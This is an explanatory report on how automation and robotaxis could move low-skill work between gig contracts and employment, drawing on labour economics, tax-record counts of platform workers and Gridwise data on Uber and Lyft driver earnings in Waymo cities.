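# How automation and AI could shift low-skill work between gig contracts and employment

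## Employees, gig workers and how automation can move people between them

Automation changes how many people a firm needs, and it can also change the kind of contract they work under. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, for example, sell car journeys through a phone app, and most of their American drivers are legally self-employed. Drivers who lose trips to robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, may find a payroll job, move to another app, or find no other work. The robotaxis still need cleaning and charging, and the people who do that may well be employees. Automation can also move people from employment to gig work, as when a company automates payroll jobs and the people it lays off start delivering food.

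### Who counts as what

Driving for an app is commodity-skill work, meaning work that many people can do after little training, so one worker easily replaces another. IZA World of Labor's *The gig economy*, a research review for policymakers, describes labour on Uber and Lyft as "essentially a commodity" because the passenger gets the same service whichever driver turns up.

An employee is on a firm's payroll. The firm controls the employee's hours and methods, and employment law protects the employee. Few ride-hailing drivers are employees, but Alto, which started in Dallas, built its service on payroll drivers in company cars. An independent contractor is legally self-employed and sells a service for a fee. Andrew Garin points out in *Is gig work transforming the labor market?* (2024) that taxi drivers in many American cities have worked this way for decades, so the practice predates the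 apps. A gig worker is an independent contractor who earns by the task, usually through an app, such as an Uber driver using her own car. A vendor employee is on the payroll of an outside company that supplies labour to another firm. Examples are an agent at an outsourced call centre who handles riders' complaints and a cleaner whom a contractor sends to a robotaxi depot.

Whether a worker is classified as an employee or a contractor makes a large financial difference. An American employee generally gets the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance. The employer also withholds income tax and pays half of the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* that platform workers mostly lack these protections. Apart from some local pay rules, minimum-wage, overtime and sick-leave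 laws do not cover them, and they do not pay into state unemployment insurance. They also pay both halves of the payroll tax, which, after a deduction, comes to about 14.1% of profit.

Running costs are larger still. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2021*, put the typical platform worker's expenses at 40 to 60% of gross receipts. A driver who takes in $30,000 and spends half of it on the car has $15,000 of profit and owes about $2,100 in payroll tax, while an employee paid $15,000 would have about $1,150 withheld. In theory contractors should earn more per hour to make up for this, and IZA World of Labor cites some evidence that they do. But many people seem to underestimate these costs. In an experiment described in *The Changing Nature of Work*, the introduction to a volume of research on work arrangements, Edward Freeland, Garin and Dmitri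 Koustas asked people to estimate take-home pay in a freelance job and an ordinary job with the same gross pay. They gave some respondents, chosen at random, information about the costs. People who did not get the detailed figures greatly underestimated freelance expenses and taxes, even if they were already self-employed.

In return, the contractor gets control over her time. According to research reviewed by IZA World of Labor, drivers who use Uber regularly over a long period get considerable value from choosing their own hours, but applicants for a more traditional job mostly put no value on it. In July 2023, 80.3% of people whose main job was independent contracting preferred it that way and 8.3% wanted an ordinary job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024). However, that group includes many estate agents and builders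 and leaves out anyone who drives on the side, so these figures are weak evidence about gig drivers.

Vendor employees keep the protection of employment law but tend to have lower pay and less health coverage than people in traditional jobs. In the same survey, 40.2% of workers supplied by contract firms had health insurance through their employer, against 54.4% of people in traditional jobs. Full-time workers at contract firms earned a median of $1,014 a week, against $1,132 in traditional jobs and $949 for independent contractors. Part of these gaps reflects differences in occupation. Garin also notes that in many cases American law does not require firms to offer employees health insurance, a pension or a stable job.

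### Why a firm hires or contracts

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) gives the classic explanation of why firms hire employees instead of buying each task in the market. Buying something in a market costs more than its price, because the buyer has to find a seller and agree terms for each purchase. A firm that hires somebody makes one open-ended agreement, under which the employee does what the manager asks, within limits. Management has costs too, so Coase argued that a firm takes work in-house up to the point where organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside. New technology can move that point either way. Coase observed that the telephone makes it easier both to run a large organisation and to deal with outsiders, and that firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls further.

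Ride-hailing apps make it very easy to use outside contractors. An algorithm sends roughly the nearest driver, and nobody negotiates. On TaskRabbit or Upwork, which connect customers with people who assemble furniture or write code, the buyer has to pick among strangers, agree on the job and the price, and worry that the worker will demand more halfway through. IZA World of Labor attributes the slower growth of such sites to these difficulties. This is a good explanation of why app contracting took over driving much faster than it took over web design, since customers don't need to search when any driver will do.

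Who should own a driver's car depends on incentives as well as transaction costs. In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argue that three choices about a job go together: how closely pay follows output, who owns the equipment, and how much freedom the worker has over methods. A driver paid by the trip in a company car has reason to drive it hard and skip the maintenance, because she gets the fares and the company bears the wear. One remedy is for her to own the car, so that she bears the wear too. The company then has little reason to supervise her hours, and she works as a contractor. The other remedy is for the company to keep the car, pay her by the hour and set rules for its use, which makes her an employee.

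The choice between employees and contractors depends a lot on how well the company can observe the driving. If it can cheaply record speed, braking and routes, it can trust other people with its vehicles, and putting drivers on payroll becomes more attractive. Economists have tested this idea on trucks with on-board computers. A robotaxi company owns expensive cars, and much of the remaining human work is looking after them. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning implies fairly directly that closely supervised people should do this work, but not whether they should be on the operator's payroll or a vendor's.

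Employment law also affects whether employees or contractors are cheaper for a firm. Garin describes a growing concern that some firms use contractor status to avoid safety rules, overtime and unemployment insurance taxes, which leaves low-paid workers bearing the risk of injury and of weeks with little work. In principle, the firm should bear those risks, since it can get through a bad month more easily than a worker can.

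### Paying for idle time

Utilisation is the share of a worker's or vehicle's available time spent on paid tasks, and it often determines which contract costs less. As an illustration that excludes the vehicle's cost, an employee might cost $25 an hour, including on-costs such as the employer's payroll tax, while a contractor costs $30 per busy hour and nothing while waiting. The employee's cost per busy hour is $25 divided by utilisation, so the two contracts cost the same when utilisation is 25/30, or about 83%.

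| Utilisation | Employee: cost per busy hour | Contractor: cost per busy hour | Contractor's earnings per available hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $41.67 | $30.00 | $18.00 |
| 83.3% | $30.00 | $30.00 | $25.00 |
| 95% | $26.32 | $30.00 | $28.50 |

At 60% the contractor is cheaper by nearly $12 per busy hour because, as the right-hand column shows, she isn't paid while she waits. The employee is cheaper at 95%.

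Uneven demand therefore favours gig work and steady demand favours payroll. Suppose a city needs 40 drivers throughout a 16-hour day, and 60 more during two rush periods of two hours each. Keeping 100 employees on shift all day at $25 an hour costs $40,000. Hiring contractors at $30 an hour for only the 880 hours needed costs $26,400. The cheapest plan, at $23,200, uses 40 employees all day and 60 contractors at rush hour. A robotaxi fleet would replace those 40 employees, because an idle vehicle also costs money. If operators size their fleets that way, the remaining human driving will be at rush hour, which suits gig contracts.

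A weakness of the example is that it fixes the contractor's price at $30. Drivers who spend 40% of their time waiting may demand more per trip. If they insisted on a set amount per available hour, the contractor's price would rise as utilisation fell, just as the employee's cost does, and the switch at 83% would disappear. The gig price stays low because some people have few other paid uses for their time at that moment, and layoffs elsewhere in the economy add to their number.

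### What automation does to the remaining work

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard economic model of automation and explain it readably in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each performed by either people or machines. Automation moves some tasks to machines, and this displacement reduces the demand for labour. Cheaper production can counteract this by raising output, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks in which people have the advantage also raise the demand for labour.

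In the simplest version, where every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending, the total wage bill is output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do. If machines cut that share from 0.8 to 0.6, output has to grow by a third (0.8/0.6 = 1.33) to restore the wage bill, unless new tasks make up the difference. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" technologies, which are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace and so displace people while adding very little output.

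A gig driver drives, cleans and refuels the car, and deals with passengers who get sick. A robotaxi takes over the driving. If fares then fall and the number of trips rises, there is more cleaning and charging to do. Driverless vehicles also create a new task, remote assistance, in which a person in a distant office advises a vehicle when it signals for help.

The task model counts labour as one quantity, whoever employs it. Adding contract type to the model separates two effects that people often confuse. First, displaced workers can change status: a bus driver on a payroll loses the job and signs up with Uber, or an Uber driver loses trips and takes warehouse shifts. Second, the remaining work can change status. For example, vacuuming a car, which a gig driver used to do on her own time, can become the job of a vendor's employee at a depot.

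Automation can shift an industry's jobs from gig contracts to employment without making any of its gig workers employees. Imagine a city where robotaxis replace all 1,000 gig drivers and create 150 payroll jobs at depots, which go to other people. All the city's ride-hailing jobs are now payroll jobs, but 600 of the former drivers have switched to delivery apps and the other 400 have no work.

Even without automation, industry statistics can show factory jobs disappearing when they have moved to a staffing company's payroll. Matthew Dey and Susan Houseman, in a study that *The Changing Nature of Work* summarises, estimate that contract workers rose from 1.7% of the workforce in core manufacturing occupations in 1990 to 10.0% in 2015. They estimate that this shift explains more than 22% of the fall in core manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2018.

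### How common gig work is

Published counts of gig work in the United States vary widely. *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (O'Bannon, 2026) cites research that found 64 million freelancers. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, found that about 1.3% of the site's user profiles listed a gig platform at the end of 2025, up from roughly 0.5% in 2018. It thinks the true share is higher because many people leave side work off their profiles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11.9 million independent contractors in July 2023, or 7.4% of workers, up from 6.9% in 2017.

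Estimates differ mostly because they cover different kinds of work. The Bureau's headline figure covers only main jobs, so it misses side work, and it includes contractors of every kind, most of whom don't work through apps. Garin notes that freelancing is the main job of 5 to 10% of full-time, full-year workers in most data sources, while more than 15% of all workers do some freelancing or self-employment over a year. Some surveys also count selling used goods or mowing a neighbour's lawn. Sampling also matters. When researchers put the same platform-work questions to several samples, volunteers from an online panel reported considerably more platform work than people in representative samples did, even after weighting.

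Tax records avoid some of these problems. Firms send the Internal Revenue Service a W-2 form for each employee and a 1099 form for each contractor they pay above a threshold. Garin and colleagues searched the 1099s for payments from more than 90 labour platforms and found 1.9 million platform workers in 2019 and about 5.6 million in 2023. Nearly all the growth came in transport and delivery, much of it apparently in food and grocery delivery, which grew rapidly in the pandemic and did not decline afterwards. The number of non-platform contractors who filed a business schedule with their tax return fell 11.5% between 2018 and 2023. Contract work of all kinds rose from 10.8% of the workforce to 11.3% over those years, but correcting for missing forms raises the 2018 figure to 11.2%.

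For most people, gig work is a second income. Before the pandemic, around 85% of platform workers also had a wage job, and Garin puts most participants' platform earnings below $2,500 a year before expenses. Garin, Jackson and Koustas found in *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?* (2022) that the share of the workforce relying on gig work as a primary job stayed roughly constant apart from the arrival of app-based transport. Among all contract workers, the share who were primarily self-employed fell from 45% in 2018 to 40% in 2023.

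Weekly figures look different. In a household survey that also counted people who sell goods or rent out property online, platform work was the main source of earnings in the survey week for 64% of those doing it. Both findings can be true if people rely on the apps for a while, perhaps between jobs, and then return to wage work. Annual figures would hide that period, which is the one that matters after a layoff.

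Tax counts also miss some platform workers. From 2017 some large platforms, chiefly ride-hailing companies, stopped sending tax forms to drivers who grossed under $20,000. Garin and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this left about 770,000 people out of the tax counts in 2018, nearly a third of platform workers. Delivery companies mostly report earnings from $600 up, so a driver who moved from rides to deliveries could look like a new entrant. The rise since 2019 may therefore be smaller than the raw count suggests, but even against a corrected 2018 total of a little over two million, the number of platform workers more than doubled by 2023.

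Some earlier figures suggested a much broader move away from employment. Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger's 2015 survey found that non-traditional work had grown by about 50% in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated its own survey in 2017 and found a slight decline, and Katz and Krueger later cut their estimate to a rise of one or two percentage points. Tax returns also seemed to show a large shift, because the share of people reporting self-employment income rose sharply between 2000 and 2014. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, traced that rise mainly to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners that at first grows with each dollar earned. While the credit is growing, a parent of one child gets about 34 cents more credit for each extra dollar of self-employment income reported and pays about 14 cents of payroll tax on it.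 The parent therefore gains about 20 cents per dollar by reporting odd-job income, or by inventing it.

In a 2022 working paper, Garin, Jackson and Koustas used first births around New Year to test whether tax credits affect whether people report self-employment. A baby born on 31 December counts towards that year's credit, unlike one born on 1 January, but by then both sets of parents have done their year's work. The researchers found that a December birth raised the probability of reporting self-employment by 1.5 percentage points in the years since 2010, with no change in what firms reported paying. They attributed up to 59% of the growth in self-employment rates to reporting behaviour, based on a comparison with childless workers. The birth test alone explains only a minority of the rise.

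The Richmond Fed's *How Prevalent Is Holding Multiple Jobs in the Postpandemic Labor Market?* reports that 5.5% of employed Americans had more than one job in July 2026, down from a peak of 6.0% at the end of 2025, and that official figures almost certainly miss some platform work. The tax counts stop at 2023, before most of the robotaxi expansion, so they show the gig workforce that automation is now reaching but not how automation has affected it.

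To tell what happened when machines took over work in a particular industry, whether driving, call handling or online freelancing, one needs answers to four questions:

1. Which tasks did the machine take?
2. What contract did the people doing those tasks have?
3. Who does the remaining human work, and on what terms?
4. Where did the displaced people go? This is often the hardest to answer, because a gig driver who stops getting trips appears in no layoff notice and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance.

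## Robotaxis and the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. In November 2026 its cars were making more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had about 4,000 cars in October. It wants 8,000 by the end of this year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and a few smaller firms also carry paying passengers.

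Waymo's weekly trips grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The company has not announced a higher number since. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates that the figure is now between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

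Miles driven are a poor measure of rides, though. In California, where operators report to the state regulator, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board. Rides in California reached a record 1.53 million in September, or about 357,000 a week, so the state probably accounts for more than half of Waymo's business. Growth may have stalled again since. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway trips in every city.

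Half a million trips a week is still a small amount of work nationally. At two trips an hour, it takes 250,000 hours of driving, or about 8,300 people working 30 hours each. The tax records show 5.6 million platform workers in 2023, though many of them deliver food rather than carry passengers. In 2025 a Morningstar analyst told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that driverless cars made under 1% of trips nationwide.

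Waymo's share is much larger in the cities where it is established. The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to an August article on a Russian technology site, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The Los Angeles figure is surprisingly high, since only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May had taken a driverless ride in the past year, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The two figures could both be right if a small group rides very often or many riders are visitors. Waymo's share of spending also overstates its share of trips, since its fares are higher.

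Waymo charges more than Uber and Lyft, but how much more is uncertain. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a blog post from March and so a weak source, puts the difference at 10 to 27%. The price-comparison company Obi has found that the difference is shrinking, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers. If Waymo charges 20% more per trip, a 15% share of spending is about 13% of trips.

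### Losing work without being laid off

Uber and Lyft drivers are mostly contractors, so when robotaxis take some of the trips, the companies send each driver fewer requests instead of laying drivers off. Drivers then wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour. Some may respond by working fewer hours, switching to food delivery, or no longer driving for the apps.

Suppose 1,000 drivers are on the road in a city, each making two trips an hour at $12 a trip, or $24 an hour. Robotaxis then take 20% of the trips, leaving 1,600 trips an hour for the human drivers. Each driver now makes 1.6 trips an hour and earns $19.20. If 200 drivers decide this isn't worth their time and leave, the remaining 800 are back to two trips and $24 an hour.

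| | Drivers | Trips per driver per hour | Hourly pay | Hourly pay of all drivers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 1,000 | 2.0 | $24.00 | $24,000 |
| Robotaxis take 20% of trips | 1,000 | 1.6 | $19.20 | $19,200 |
| 200 drivers leave | 800 | 2.0 | $24.00 | $19,200 |

Hourly pay is $24 in both the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row a fifth of the drivers have gone, along with a fifth of the total earnings. If every driver stayed and worked a fifth fewer hours, hourly pay would still be $24, but a driver who used to work 30 hours a week would earn $576 instead of $720. So hourly pay is a poor measure of the harm to drivers unless we also know how many people are driving and for how long.

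How many drivers leave depends on their alternatives. If the next best use of their time is worth $21 an hour, drivers leave until pay climbs back to $21, when 914 remain ($19,200 divided by $21). If they have nowhere else to go, nobody leaves and pay stays at $19.20. Hourly pay may therefore stay low because drivers are stuck, or recover quickly because many have found something else.

Robotaxis attract some passengers who would otherwise have walked, driven or stayed at home, so human drivers lose a smaller percentage of their trips than the robotaxis' market share. If the total number of trips grows by 10% and robotaxis carry 20% of the new total, human drivers still make 88% as many trips as before (1.1 × 0.8), a loss of 12%. However, if drivers' costs stay the same, their net pay falls by a larger percentage than their gross pay. A driver who grosses $24 and spends $12 on the car has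 $12 left. If her gross pay falls 20% to $19.20 and her costs don't change, because she drives around while waiting for passengers or has the same car loan to pay off, she has $7.20 left, which is 40% less.

### Driver earnings in robotaxi cities, 2024 to 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings and mileage. It has compared cities with robotaxis to the country as a whole three times.

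Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (August 2025) compares July 2024 with July 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. Hourly pay fell in all four cities while rising slightly nationwide. The percentages below are changes in medians. The last column is a rough estimate of the change in hours worked, found by dividing the change in monthly pay by the change in hourly pay. Medians don't divide exactly, so only the large differences are meaningful.

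| | Trips per hour | Pay per trip | Hourly pay | Monthly pay | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −5.1% | −3.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% | +16% |
| Los Angeles | −9.9% | +0.4% | −4.7% | −18.4% | −14% |
| Phoenix | +0.9% | −2.4% | −3.8% | −9.0% | −5% |
| Austin | +1.3% | −5.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% | −2% |
| Nationwide | −2.7% | +3.4% | +1.0% | +8.0% | +7% |

Los Angeles looks most like the worked example. Drivers there got far fewer trips per hour and seem to have cut their hours, so monthly pay fell about four times as much as hourly pay. San Francisco drivers apparently worked considerably longer to make up for lower hourly pay. Their monthly pay kept up with the rest of the country, but monthly pay alone doesn't show the extra hours.

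The pay falls in Phoenix and Austin are harder to explain by robotaxis taking trips from drivers. Drivers there made slightly more trips per hour than a year earlier, and their hourly pay fell because each trip paid less. Waymo's service in Austin had opened only in March 2025, with about 100 cars, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, yet some experienced drivers in the city reported that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40%. Waymo's Californian cars now average roughly 24 trips a day. At that rate, 100 cars would make about 17,000 trips a week, enough work for 280 people driving 30 hours each. That seems unlikely to reduce drivers' income by a third across a whole metropolitan area, and Gridwise's median for Austin was a 7% fall.

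Another limitation is that the July 2024 baseline already includes robotaxis in Phoenix, where Waymo had run commercially since October 2020, and in San Francisco, where it expanded on 25 June 2024. In those cities, the change over the following year reflects the growth of robotaxis but not any effect of their arrival. Only Los Angeles, where service launched in November 2024, and Austin have a baseline from before the service began.

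The next comparison, which Gridwise Analytics (2026) released in January, added Atlanta and ran to the end of 2025. Trips per hour in the five robotaxi cities were 5.3% lower in the fourth quarter than a year before, compared with a 2.6% fall nationwide. Los Angeles again had the largest fall, at nearly 10%. Hourly gross pay fell 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix but rose 1.8% nationally, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. These losses are smaller than those in the July figures, although Waymo was much bigger by then.

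Quartz reports that drivers' utilisation fell about as much in the robotaxi cities (2.5%) as nationwide (2.1%). If drivers in robotaxi cities made 5.3% fewer trips per hour but were busy for only 2.5% less of the time, their average trip must have lasted about 3% longer. Robotaxis may have taken short trips within the city and left drivers with the longer ones, or traffic may have slowed. Either way, the drop in trips per hour overstates the paid time drivers lost.

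The latest figures, in Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compare the second quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. In these figures, the main change is in the platform fee, the part of the rider's fare that Uber or Lyft keeps. The median fee rate fell by 17.6% in the five cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. In San Francisco, it fell from 19.0% of the fare to 10.2%. The typical rider there still paid $16.95, but the company's cut fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter.

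The 16% rise in San Francisco drivers' earnings over two years is about what they would have got if the national rise in monthly pay, 8% in the year to July 2025, had continued for a second year. It could still be good news for them, and it fits the explanation that Uber and Lyft, facing a rival with no drivers, gave up some of their margin to keep their own. But the figure could also rise without anyone earning more. If five drivers make $1,000, $2,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $9,000 in a quarter, the median is $6,000. If the two who earn least quit, the median becomes $8,000. Data from an earnings app are especially prone to this problem because people who quit driving stop using the app.

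The outcome was worse in Los Angeles. The fee rate there fell by only 3.3%, and drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise's analysis, reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The declines in hours and total pay, which appear in each round of figures, are what we would expect if robotaxis were displacing drivers.

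### Other explanations for the figures

Gridwise states that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in a market. One way to check is to see whether cities with more robotaxis saw bigger changes. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates from September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

| | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Change in platform fee rate, Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 |
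|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | over 500 | −12.9% |
| Austin | over 300 | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | over 200 | −28.7% |

Apart from San Francisco, the fee rate did not fall more in cities with more robotaxis. Among the other four cities, it fell most where there were fewest robotaxis. Fleet size is a crude measure because Los Angeles is much bigger than San Francisco, but robotaxis' share of spending doesn't explain the difference either. Robotaxis had 15% of spending in both cities, yet the fee rate fell 14 times as much in San Francisco. Something other than the number of robotaxis must explain most of the difference.

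California's insurance rules may be one factor in drivers' earnings. Since 2014 the state had required ride-hailing trips to carry $1 million of cover for injuries caused by a driver with little or no insurance. In 2025 legislators took up SB 371, a bill to cut that sum, whose author wanted to make rides cheaper, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Uber now carries $60,000 of this cover per person and $300,000 per crash. The consultancy BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of AB 2293 on California Stakeholders* (2025) had argued that the old rule probably raised fares, and that a lower limit could leave more money for riders and drivers.

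The change therefore falls in the middle of the two years that Gridwise compared, and cheaper insurance could explain how San Francisco drivers earned more while riders paid the same. If Uber's insurance bill counts as part of the platform fee, it could also explain some of the fall in the fee. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same law applies in Los Angeles, where the fee hardly moved, and doesn't apply in Atlanta or Austin, where the fee fell a good deal.

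Demand also varies for local reasons. Protests in Los Angeles reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025, and may well have kept Uber's passengers at home in July, the month Gridwise measured. But they can't explain the similar fall in trips per hour in the last quarter of the year, after the disruption had ended. Drivers' costs also make changes in take-home pay hard to judge. Drivers in Atlanta complain of falling incomes, but their union has no aggregated figures and accepts that fuel, insurance and maintenance could be part of the reason, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

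Growth in the number of drivers may be the most important alternative explanation for lower hourly pay. In the worked example, 250 new drivers would cut hourly pay from $24 to $19.20 even with no robotaxis ($24,000 shared among 1,250 drivers). People who lose jobs elsewhere and start driving reduce trips per hour just as Waymo does. Gridwise's national baseline removes this problem only if new drivers join at the same rate everywhere. They may not, because the robotaxi cities include San Francisco and Austin, whose technology industries can grow or shrink out of step with the rest of the country.

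A causal study would need to follow drivers week by week through a Waymo launch and compare them with drivers in similar cities that Waymo had not yet reached. Waymo has opened in enough places in 2026 to make such a study possible, with San Diego, Tampa and Denver all starting on 1 September. A sudden withdrawal of robotaxis would be even better, because its effect would be hard to confuse with a gradual trend. Waymo's freeway pause this summer was probably too small a change to use, since its Californian rides in July and August were only about 9% below June's. With robotaxis at 15% of the market, that is little more than 1% of all trips, which ordinary week-to-week variation would easily hide. The storms that stopped Waymo's Bay Area service for two days in late November removed all the robotaxis at once, but they presumably also changed how many people wanted a ride.

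My reading of this evidence would be overstated if it went further than Los Angeles.

In Los Angeles, trips per hour, hours worked and total pay all fell after robotaxis launched during the comparison period, which is consistent with displacement. In the other four cities, some measures are consistent with displacement and others are not.

### Two models of the transition

Economic models can at least show which outcomes are possible. Francisco Castro of UCLA, Jian Gao of Amazon and Sébastien Martin of Northwestern University modelled a platform that adds driverless cars while still using human drivers. UCLA Anderson Review summarises their working paper in *Uber's Conundrum*.

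They argue that once a platform has bought driverless cars, it makes more by sending them the best trips, because a car costs money whether or not it is carrying anyone, while a driver costs money only when she has a passenger. Drivers get the remaining trips, so their earnings fall and some quit. The danger is that more drivers quit than the new cars can replace. If one robotaxi can do the work of three drivers, 100 new robotaxis make up for the loss of 300 drivers, but if 400 leave, the city has fewer rides than before.

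In the worked example above, which treats all trips as alike, drivers stopped leaving once pay had returned to $24, and every passenger still got a ride. If robotaxis take the busiest streets, the remaining drivers face long waits in places where few people want a car, so pay may stay low even after many drivers have gone, leading more to leave.

The researchers tested this with 1.1 million real trips in New York City, taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days in January 2020. Their simulator sent the nearest car to each request and predicted how drivers would respond as the number of driverless cars grew. With 13,000 human drivers and no driverless cars, 93% of people who asked for a ride got one. When service fell below a set level, the platform gave human drivers priority again to slow their departure until it had enough cars of its own. By the end, the platform ran 9,000 driverless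 cars and had no human drivers, and 84% of people who asked for a ride got one.

Each driverless car served about 30% more requests than a human-driven one had, but service got worse because the platform ended up with 31% fewer cars and put them where they made the most money. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waits grew by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs.

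I would trust the direction of these results more than the numbers.

The simulation covers two midday hours in the country's densest city, and the rate at which drivers quit is a prediction. UCLA Anderson Review also mentions a study by other researchers in which driverless cars need not harm drivers and might benefit them, depending on how the platform assigns trips.

Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu studied a different case, in which a platform such as Uber competes with a company that owns its robotaxis. Their paper is forthcoming in *Management Science*, and Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes its results. A platform can put more drivers on the road within hours by taking a smaller commission, and fewer by taking a larger one. A robotaxi company has to buy cars to add capacity, and it can lose a lot of money on them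 if it later has to cut fares. The researchers conclude that the platform usually has the better business unless robotaxis become much cheaper to run.

Passengers pay lower fares in this model but wait longer, because the low fares attract more riders than the extra cars can handle. Profits fall for both companies. The model's results for drivers are more limited, but they imply that a platform under pressure from robotaxis may give drivers a bigger share of each fare. The shrinking platform fee in San Francisco is consistent with this, but the nearly unchanged fee in Los Angeles is not.

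Both situations exist today. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymos through Uber, which also offers human drivers, so the UCLA model is the closer fit. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo sells rides through its own app and competes with Uber, as in the Maryland model. In either case, much depends on the cost of a robotaxi ride. S&P Global projects that robotaxis will need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, according to Gridwise Analytics, while human-driven rides now cost around $3.25 a mile. At close to $1 a mile, robotaxis would have a very large cost advantage, which the Maryland researchers treat as a distant possibility.

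### Will platforms keep people for the peaks?

Many people in the industry expect a lasting mix, with robotaxis handling steady demand and human drivers working the busy periods, as in the earlier example of a city that needs 40 drivers all day and 60 more at rush hour. Axios reports that Uber argues for a managed system that combines people and driverless cars.

Even if this is right, most of the work would disappear. In that example, human drivers worked 880 hours a day, and only the 240 hours worked at rush hour would remain, a fall of 73%. The number of drivers needed at the busiest moment would fall by much less, from 100 to 60, so the platform could truthfully say that it still relied on most of its drivers.

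The jobs would also suit different people. Someone who drives eight hours a day at $24 an hour takes in $192. Driving only the four rush hours, she would take in $96, and would need $48 an hour to keep her income. Someone with a wage job, as most platform workers had before the pandemic, might be happy with the $96 as extra money. Platforms could therefore fill the peaks fairly cheaply with people who drive on the side, while those who drive for a living would have to find other work.

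Whether human drivers keep the rush-hour work depends on what a robotaxi costs. A rush-hour driver paid $96 a day on 250 working days a year costs $24,000 a year, or $120,000 over five years. If an operator can buy a robotaxi and run it at rush hour for less than that over five years, it has no reason to leave those hours to a human driver. Higher pay at busy times makes the robotaxi more attractive, and at $48 an hour the break-even cost rises to $240,000. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's cost per car. Hong reported that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but those figures include other businesses.

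Waymo doesn't seem to be limiting itself to steady demand, which would keep its cars busy nearly all the time. In California, almost half their miles are empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, so it will probably have plenty of spare cars at rush hour too.

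Some evidence points the other way. In the robotaxi cities, average bonus pay per trip rose from $0.50 to $1.43 between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, much faster than elsewhere, while incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Gridwise has described incentives as including "streaks" and "quests", which reward a driver for completing many trips. If the bonuses are mostly extra pay for busy times and places, platforms in these cities have started paying less for loyalty and more for working when needed, which is how one would pay a workforce meant to cover peak demand.

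Human drivers are also useful when robotaxis can't run. Since November, robotaxis have been unable to make freeway trips, and for two days they couldn't run anywhere in the Bay Area. This gives platforms a reason to keep some drivers even where robotaxis are cheap, though better software could remove that reason.

Platforms can reserve peak-hour trips for human drivers only where they control how trips are assigned. Uber assigns them in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo plans to launch its own app in Atlanta in early 2028. In a city where passengers book through Waymo's app, human drivers keep peak-hour trips only if Waymo runs out of cars or charges more than Uber.

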